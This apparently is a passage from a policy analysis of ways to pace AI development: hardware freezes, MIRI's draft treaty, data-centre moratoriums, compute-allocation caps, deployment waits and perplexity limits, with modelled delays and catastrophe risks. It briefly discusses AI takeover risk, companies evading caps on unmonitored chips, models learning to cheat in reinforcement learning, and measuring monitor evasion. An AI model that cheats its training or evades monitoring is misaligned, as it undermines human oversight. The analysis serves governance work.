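| Sales of AI chips | Factories can fill warehouses | Within months |
| New data-centre projects | Builders finish current sites, and owners put newer chips in old buildings | After two years or more |
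| All data-centre building and upgrading | Chip makers sell to other countries | Almost at once, but only where the rule applies |

Stopping sales of lithography machines would take the longest to have an effect. If factories kept producing as much computing power each year as they did last year, the world's stock would still be 2.8 times larger after three years, compared with 16 times larger with no limit.

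Limits early in the chip supply chain are also slower to undo, which helps if the danger is a sudden restart. A chip factory takes years to build, so a country that had stopped expanding its factories could not make up the lost output quickly. If it had only banned chip sales for three years, the unsold chips might be waiting in warehouses, and lifting the ban would release them all within months, creating the usual kind of hardware overhang.

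### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed proposal to restrict both hardware and research. It sets out the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The November 2025 draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Some developers had already exceeded the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released in China in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

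Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. A cheat who kept exactly 16 chips at home could not get far with a new model:

16 chips × 990 trillion operations a second × 50% use ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 a second

time needed for 10^24 operations ≈ 4 years

But the same chips could do 10^23 operations in less than five months, so the limit is much weaker against someone who already has a strong model and wants to train it further.

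The treaty allows chip production to continue. Inspectors would track every new chip so that nobody could smuggle it out of the monitored system, and people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and factories instead, after which a country that broke the treaty might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They left the chips in place to preserve safe uses of AI and make the treaty more acceptable, even though this shortens the breakout time.

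Scher and colleagues are reluctant to ban research but think it is necessary. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to cut the 16-chip limit by a factor of 27 after three years, to less than one H100, to keep the same protection. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and inspectors might have little warning of another discovery that large. Somebody might even find an approach to AI that needs few chips. The ban would cover research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would enforce it through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes the ban easier to enforce than rules covering a whole industry.

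Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, and risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections. Governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, although Scher and colleagues think that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and they acknowledge that no government is ready to sign the treaty.

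### Data-centre moratoriums in late 2026

Limits on hardware have much more political support in the United States than MIRI's treaty does, mostly for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. People object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is the strictest national proposal. It would ban building or upgrading any data centre that develops or runs AI at scale, and most others above 20 megawatts with equipment suited to AI. Builders would have to stop work even on half-finished sites. The ban would last until Congress expressly ended it, after passing laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers from losing their jobs to AI and shared the gains with the public. The bill would also forbid exports of AI chips to countries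 without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

The bill is almost the reverse of a research-only pause. It doesn't limit training runs or research into better methods, so companies could keep improving their models with the chips they have.

When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming members called for the bill's passage two weeks later. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump, whose administration promotes data centres, could veto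 it.

New York has gone furthest among the states. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July suspends state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until officials finish a review, which she expects to take about a year, according to a law firm's account (Foley, 2026, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*). Projects that have complete applications or need only local approval can go ahead. The legislature has passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but it had not yet reached Hochul in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Legislators in Virginia have also proposed moratoriums (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*). In Washington State, the governor prefers tighter regulation, while campaigners are pressing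 for a halt (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

Cities and counties have acted faster. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballots on data centres held by 4 November. Memphis, home of the largest known AI data centre, has a temporary pause and is working on permanent rules. State legislatures have also become less eager to attract the industry. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 11 per cent of recent bills on data centres offered new or larger incentives, down from 32 per cent in the previous few years.

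So far this has barely affected the supply of compute. More than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those projects would use 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that developers expect to bring online in 2027. A company that can't build in one county can usually build in another, so local bans will do little to slow AI unless states or the federal government stop companies from building elsewhere.

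### Whether slower hardware slows software

Researchers use compute to test ideas as well as to train finished models. If good ideas depend on large experiments, slowing hardware growth would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, so a hardware limit would have some of the same effect as a research ban.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how strong this effect could be. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

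time horizon = a function of (algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra compute speeds up research more. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve. The second equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck.

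If E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Both sources of progress then depend on the growth of compute, and so does the time horizon:

new horizon growth / old horizon growth = new compute growth / old compute growth

If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would also grow half as fast. An estimate that counted only the direct effect of smaller training runs would give a much smaller slowdown.

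To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used nearly the same methods for every size. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. This supports the first equation but provides little evidence about the second, which matters most for a hardware freeze.

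They then applied the formula to OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, which grows more slowly after about 2028. On the old trend, models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but with slower compute growth they would not reach that level until 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

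Accounting for human researchers changes the result only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI in which labour has twice the weight of compute in research. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6x a year, far more slowly than its compute. If compute stopped growing and staff kept growing at that rate, progress would eventually fall to about an eighth of its previous pace.

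The dates are already outdated. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If time horizons depended strictly on compute, compute growth would have had to rise from 5x a year to about 23x, and no such rise appears in Epoch AI's figures for training runs or chip sales. METR has changed some of its tasks, and estimates of training compute can miss much of the reinforcement learning. Even so, the acceleration suggests that methods can improve faster than compute growth would allow in this model.

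### Stopping hardware growth completely

A simpler estimate gives the effect of a complete stop. Suppose half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half of that depends on having ever more hardware. Then, if hardware stopped growing:

progress left = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Progress would slow to a quarter of its old pace, so a milestone two years away would instead take eight. The next table varies both assumptions, with training compute growing 5x a year before the freeze.

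| Algorithmic progress before the freeze | Pace if a quarter of it depends on more hardware | If half does | If three quarters does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 6x a year | 40% | 26% | 13% |
| 10x a year | 44% | 29% | 15% |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports the right-hand side of the table because it traces most past gains to two changes that save more compute at larger scales. But a freeze could still let developers use both on the large clusters they already own.

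The slowdown would also take time to develop. Researchers would keep all the chips they had on the day of the freeze, and would lose only the larger experiments they would otherwise have run later. The second equation above shows how this might go. Suppose four times the compute makes research twice as fast, as in Gan's scenario, so λ is 0.5. The estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at 0.95, so β is about 0.53. With experiments held at a fixed size and algorithms improving 6x a year at the start:

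algorithmic efficiency after t years = (1 + 0.94t)^1.9

| Year of the freeze | Improvement in algorithms during that year | Overall progress, compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5x | 37% |
| 2 | 2.1x | 22% |
| 3 | 1.7x | 16% |
| 5 | 1.4x | 10% |
| 10 | 1.2x | 5% |

Progress averages a quarter of its old pace over the first three years, in line with the simple estimate, but only about an eighth over ten years. A hardware freeze therefore slows progress gradually. Companies would notice little difference in the first few months, particularly if they could still install chips they had ordered.

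### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

All this assumes that AI doesn't take over the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could soon add enormously to human research effort, since the total mental work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Some of this growth comes from new chips and would stop in a freeze. The rest comes from better algorithms, which let the same chips run more copies of a model and make each copy more capable. Those copies could find even better algorithms, so progress might speed up without new hardware.

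Whether it does depends on how much research labour each improvement adds. Suppose labour grows in proportion to A^m. With m at 1, doubling efficiency doubles the labour. With m at 2, it quadruples it, because the copies are also better researchers. If labour and compute both contribute to research and α is labour's weight, then with hardware fixed:

growth rate of efficiency ∝ A^(mαλ − β)

Progress speeds up if mα × (λ/β) is above 1. In the estimate for OpenAI, α is 0.67 and λ/β is 0.95, so m has to be above about 1.6, which means every doubling of efficiency has to triple useful research labour. If a doubling of efficiency only doubles the number of copies, progress slows down as improvements get harder to find. If the copies also become much better at research, a hardware freeze might not prevent a rapid takeoff.

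The estimate is fragile, because it comes from one company's history with human researchers. The formula also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute for experiments, which seems unlikely. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a tenth of OpenAI's research compute goes into training its models and the rest into experiments. A company would probably not spend so much on experiments if clever people could easily do without them. The copies also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for the experiments they propose.

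However, AI agents have already found useful training methods through small experiments, as Chen and colleagues showed for alignment. Some methods that work on small models also work on large ones, and researchers limited by ideas or programming time could find these much faster with AI's help. Post-training is another likely source of gains, because it starts from a model that already exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training improvements are worth 3x a year on top of better algorithms for the main training run. Labour can probably replace a good deal of compute in this kind of work, but less in work that needs tests on the largest models. Nobody has yet tested how much faster a research team works when it gets far more AI help but no more chips.

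### Better methods waiting for chips

A hardware freeze creates the reverse of the overhang in a research-only pause, because algorithms improve while the stock of chips stays the same. In the three-year example above, algorithms become about 13 times as efficient, so each chip that arrives after the freeze can do about 13 times as much useful training as it could have before.

Freezing hardware while research continues is usually less dangerous than halting research while hardware accumulates. If research is legal, companies use each new method as they find it, so few gains accumulate. After a research halt, a company might increase its training compute 125-fold as fast as its engineers could manage. After a hardware freeze, it would have to wait for factories and data centres, and new chips would arrive over several years. In Gan's scenario, this loss of speed removes the benefit of a pause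 in which researchers learn nothing, but it also removes the danger if risk rises much faster than speed.

If governments instead freeze hardware and cap training runs but let researchers keep looking for better methods, companies could test ideas in small experiments but not apply them at full scale, and the gains would build up out of sight. Those gains could be used much sooner than new hardware, since a company can install a new training method on all its chips in days. A training method can also be stolen by carrying it out of the building. At the current growth rate of the world's stock of chips, one discovery as large as the transformer would be worth more than two years of new hardware, and anyone who broke the rules could get the whole benefit at once.

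A government can reduce this danger by also banning research, as MIRI proposes, or by lowering the training limit as methods improve. MIRI's treaty would let its director-general change the limits immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. Lowering the limit works only if officials know about the new method. A combined halt is therefore also vulnerable to secret research, though a secret team would have fewer chips on which to use its discoveries.

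### What a freeze would cost

A halt to chip production would leave today's chips working, but owners couldn't replace those that fail. If a tenth of chips failed each year, only about a third of today's stock would still work after a decade, so a long freeze on hardware would need to allow replacements.

Ordinary users would lose less from slower hardware if software kept improving. Epoch AI's figures imply that better software and other changes let the same chips run about 1.8 times as many AI agents after a year. If that continued, users could get considerably more from the same chips each year. A research halt would remove much of this gain, though it would also free the chips developers now use for training and experiments. Once those chips were taken, a hospital or weather service that wanted more computing power would have to outbid another user.

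Slowing hardware would probably hurt safety research and defence less than it would hurt customers, because extra chips help most safety and defence work only modestly. The exceptions are experiments on the largest models and constant monitoring of AI systems, which both use a lot of compute. Governments could reserve chips for these uses, but that would leave fewer for paying customers.

A sudden freeze could do much more financial damage, because it would hurt the companies that make AI chips and build data centres, along with their workers and lenders. Each year of further investment makes a halt more expensive, which is an argument for acting early if governments intend to act at all.

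A country that froze its hardware while others kept building would also lose its lead. If American companies had ten times as much compute as Chinese ones and China's stock grew 2.5x a year, China would catch up in two and a half years. Export controls could delay this, since China still depends on foreign technology for its best chips, but they would also give China more reason to build its own supply chain.

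Because of delays in the supply chain, whether slowing hardware is worth these drawbacks depends partly on how long the research pause lasts. In a pause of less than a year, most of the chips due to arrive would already be in production or on order, so only a rule that stopped their delivery or installation would make much difference. In a pause of five or ten years, nearly all the dangerous growth in hardware would come from factories and data centres not yet built, and a limit on them would have time to work.

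## Limiting what hardware is used for instead of how much exists

Limits on chip supply take years to have their full effect, and they hurt everyone who uses AI. Governments could instead let the supply grow and restrict what AI companies use chips for. Companies could then use new chips to serve customers and do safety research, while research that makes models more capable slowed down. The risk of a later jump in capabilities would depend on how much compute the rule kept out of capability research, and how suddenly companies could move it back.

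### Moving compute away from capability research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) set out a plan of this kind for the AI Futures Project. An AI company would first log every job run on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who started it, which chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any AI agents it launched. For a customer's request, it would record whether the company trains on the conversation.

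The company would then convert all chip time into one unit, such as hours on an H100, and classify the jobs using both AI and human judgement. Capability research would include experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and any AI agents that help with either. Work that advances both safety and capability would count as capability research. The company would also estimate how many chips are idle.

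The company would then publish the totals. In a longer version with the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks, checked by an independent auditor. Each report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. They want companies to report this where false statements are punishable by law, such as in financial disclosures.

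Once outsiders can trust the figures, the company can cap capability research and move the chips elsewhere. Larsen and Dean give this example:

| Use of the company's chips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers and safety researchers would each get nearly three times as much compute as before, so users would lose much less than under a hardware freeze. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

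Gan's formulas give a delay of similar size. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, cutting capability research's share of compute from 64 to 15 per cent roughly halves the speed of that research and lengthens an 18-month takeoff to 27 months. This is only a weak check on the estimate, because Gan's scenario relies on judgements by the same forecasting group.

### Why a percentage cap loosens

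A cap of 15 per cent limits a share, and the company's total compute keeps growing:

compute for capability research = permitted share × total compute

time until research regains its old compute = log(old share / permitted share) / log(yearly growth in total compute)

If a company's compute grows 2.5x a year, as the world's stock of chips does, the compute it uses for capability research returns to its pre-cap amount after about 19 months. The middle columns of the next table give research compute as a multiple of that amount. The last column gives the share of the company's compute that would keep research compute at its level on the cap's first day.

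| Years after the cap begins | No cap | 15% cap | Share needed to hold research compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.59 | 6% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 3.7 | 1% |

Restricting research to a fixed percentage of compute therefore delays it by a limited amount, however long the restriction lasts. In Gan's model, the delay cannot exceed the time the company's hardware takes to grow enough to make up for the cut. This maximum is 19 months if compute grows 2.5x a year, and less than 13 months if it quadruples each year. Gan points out that the company could shorten the delay further by buying chips faster. It would need 4.3 times as many chips to restore its old research speed, and could earn money from customers on the 85 per cent not used for research.

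The same loosening keeps the overhang small. Under the cap, capability research always has about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise get, whether the cap lasts one year or ten. If the cap suddenly ended, research compute would rise 4.3-fold and research would go about twice as fast. After a three-year halt, a developer could restart with 16 times the compute and do research four times as fast. Under the percentage cap, developers use most of the new hardware as it arrives, so less is left to cause a jump.

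A regulator could reduce the permitted share every year to keep research compute constant, as in the table's last column. That would slow AI for much longer, but hardware would build up almost as it does during a halt. If the cap then ended after three years, the company could raise its research compute from 1 to 64 per cent of the total, a factor of 67. The factor is larger than 16 because it includes the initial cut as well as the growth in hardware. A compute cap that delays AI for longer is therefore more dangerous if it ends abruptly.

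### Compute floors

A regulator can also set minimum shares for the work it wants more of. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposed tentative rules for American companies. According to Gan, one of them would reserve at least 70 per cent of a company's compute for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research.

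Gan tests a slightly looser version, with 7.7 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety research. Takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The floors also slow development most when the danger is lowest. By Gan's formulas, the developer spends 2.5 times as long as usual at the first level of capability but only about 27 per cent longer at the last, because new hardware has made up most of the difference by then. So a fixed floor does little for anyone who wants more time with the most capable models before moving on.

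The floors do much better if safety research works. With 25 per cent of compute instead of 5, safety researchers learn about 1.6 times as fast, and they have an extra year to do it. Gan compared several rules under ten versions of the safety technology, which differed, for example, in whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve and whether danger continues after takeoff. Gan adjusted each rule to cause about a year's delay and kept the probability of catastrophe without any rule at 75 per cent.

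| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Compute floors | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| Cap on monthly risk | From a fall of 74 to a rise of 24 |
| Older models for AI research | From a fall of 36 to a rise of 12 |

The two rules that move chips to safety research early lowered the risk in every version. Rules that cause most of their delay late in takeoff sometimes raised it, because they kept dangerous models around for longer. But all ten versions assume that safety research achieves something, so the wide range for the floors mostly reflects how little anyone knows about how productive that research is.

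### How companies could evade a compute cap

A brief from the UN (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Allocation is harder to verify because somebody has to judge what each job was for.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition can exactly separate capability research from other work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no compute for safety research or customers. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which keeps the rule simple but could miss an important discovery made in a small experiment.

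A company could also do the forbidden work on chips it doesn't report, perhaps by renting them from someone else. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this threatens nearly every way of slowing AI, including rules that aren't about compute. For example, a company that has promised not to use a new model in its research could break that promise by running the model on unmonitored chips.

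Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15 per cent cap might use 21 per cent, and its research would go about 18 per cent faster than it should. The cap would still work, but a regulator who had lowered the cap to 1 per cent could no longer tell whether the company was obeying. Auditing error therefore limits how far a government can tighten the cap as hardware grows.

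### A wait before new models help with research

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different restriction in an essay published on 30 November 2026. After developing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to stop AI from building its successors faster than people can follow.

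Lifland estimates that starting this in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that this would apply to every small improvement. The delay builds up because each model arrives late and then has to wait as well.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping to it throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Lifland's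 modelling gives a lasting delay of only two or three days, because the company would keep doing research in the meantime and recover about 39 of the 42 days. He thinks the estimated delay is slightly too low. These are modelled results, but they show that a research delay may achieve little if it stops only one training run.

A waiting period doesn't limit hardware, so a company can run its older models on more and more chips. The wait creates only a small overhang, because each model becomes available for research when its own wait ends, but the overhang grows as progress speeds up. In the last three months of Gan's unpaused takeoff, models become about 3.2 times as productive at research. A company that dropped a 90-day wait at that point could immediately speed up its research by nearly as much, though the actual jump would be smaller because the wait would already have slowed development.

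The rule is also hard to apply to a model that improves a little every week. If the wait covers only models that are "significantly" more capable, a company could release many small upgrades and never trigger it. If it covers every upgrade, someone has to track which version each researcher and AI agent is using.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine the wait with a compute cap. The cap slows research at once, and the wait gives more of its benefit later. This partly makes up for the way a percentage cap loosens over time. A bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026 does combine them. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe it, the bill would start on 1 April 2027 and cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing the most advanced AI and have trained a model with more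 than 10^25 operations. During the wait, a company could still test a new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. Members of the AI Futures Project advised one of the bill's sponsors, so their enthusiasm for it is no surprise.

### Limits on capability

Unlike a percentage cap, a limit on how capable a model may be doesn't loosen as the number of chips grows. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own abilities grew.

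Such a rule needs a measure of capability. A week earlier Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, already used privately. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run, before any later training. The test goes through a text the model has never seen and checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

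loss = −average of ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI runs the test on its own unpublished computer code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. This is a drop in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, which means the uncertainty fell from that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific goal.

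Loss has some advantages. It is a single number that doesn't depend on how many chips a company used, and it accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on training compute doesn't. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that loss has remained useful while many tests of AI have become obsolete.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but gave three objections, and published the company's own loss figures with the reply. The most basic objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after the main training run. The next table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), alongside scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

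| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o even though their losses were almost the same, and it was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. So if OpenAI had agreed in 2023 to a minimum loss just below GPT-4's, it could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

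Ivanov estimated this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best such models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to them, and companies under a limit would have more reason to improve their later training.

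Kaplan also objects that developers can change the score without changing what the model can do. For example, if a model lowered the probability it gave to every correct token by 5 per cent, its loss would rise by 0.05. According to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI needed more than two years to reduce its loss by that much before 2026. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and harder to manipulate than a company's own written argument that its model is safe.

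Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than the training it replaces because a model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare losses between companies or easily check them from outside. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays proposes outside checks. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and would place independent evaluators inside companies.

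A limit on loss alone would partly hide the overhang. While it lasted, hardware would accumulate, and companies could look for better methods for the main training run without using them at full scale. They would also become much better at reinforcement learning. If the limit ended, a company could train a much stronger base model and immediately apply what it had learned about the later stages. Because the published loss would have stayed flat, nobody could have used it to estimate the size of the jump.

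A limit on overall capability would avoid this gap because it would count gains from every stage of training. But hardware would still accumulate, so the reward for breaking the limit would grow each year.

### Raising the ceiling gradually

Any limit that stores up hardware needs a safe way to end, such as the gradually rising ceiling that Stein-Perlman suggested for AI Impacts. For a cap on training compute, the ceiling has to rise faster than hardware grows or the overhang will never shrink:

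gap after a year = gap now × yearly growth in hardware / yearly rise in the ceiling

Suppose that after a three-year cap, developers could do training runs 16 times larger than the cap allows, and that hardware keeps growing 2.5x a year. Before the cap, the largest runs grew 5x a year. The third column compares growth in training compute with that 5x trend on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly rise in the ceiling | Gap after one year | Growth compared with the old trend | Years until the gap closes |
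|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40x | 0 | Never |
| 2.5x | 16x | 0.6 | Never |
| 5x | 8x | 1 | 4 |
| 10x | 4x | 1.4 | 2 |
| 25x | 1.6x | 2 | 1.2 |

A regulator could therefore use up the whole overhang in four years without letting training compute grow faster than it did before the cap. If the regulator removed the ceiling all at once, developers could use the same hardware as soon as their engineers were ready. Percentage caps can also be lifted gradually. Raising the share for capability research from 15 to 64 per cent over two years would make research compute grow about 5x a year, instead of jumping 4.3-fold in a day.

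For a limit on loss, the size of each step matters just as much. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A step of 0.01 would have taken more than five months at the earlier pace, but now takes about three weeks. If the regulator fixed the steps in advance and progress sped up again, companies would reach each new limit almost as soon as it took effect, leaving little time to examine one model before training the next.

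Pachocki's proposal avoids this by making each step depend on evidence of better monitoring, regardless of the date. That protects people better if safety research is slow. But the overhang keeps growing until the evidence arrives, and companies with idle hardware will press for an easier test. A ceiling that rises on a fixed schedule is more predictable and gives companies less reason to fight it, but it lets models become more capable even if nobody has learned how to control them. A regulator could limit how much the ceiling rises each year and also require safety tests before each step, so that passing several tests at once would not bring several years of idle hardware into use together.
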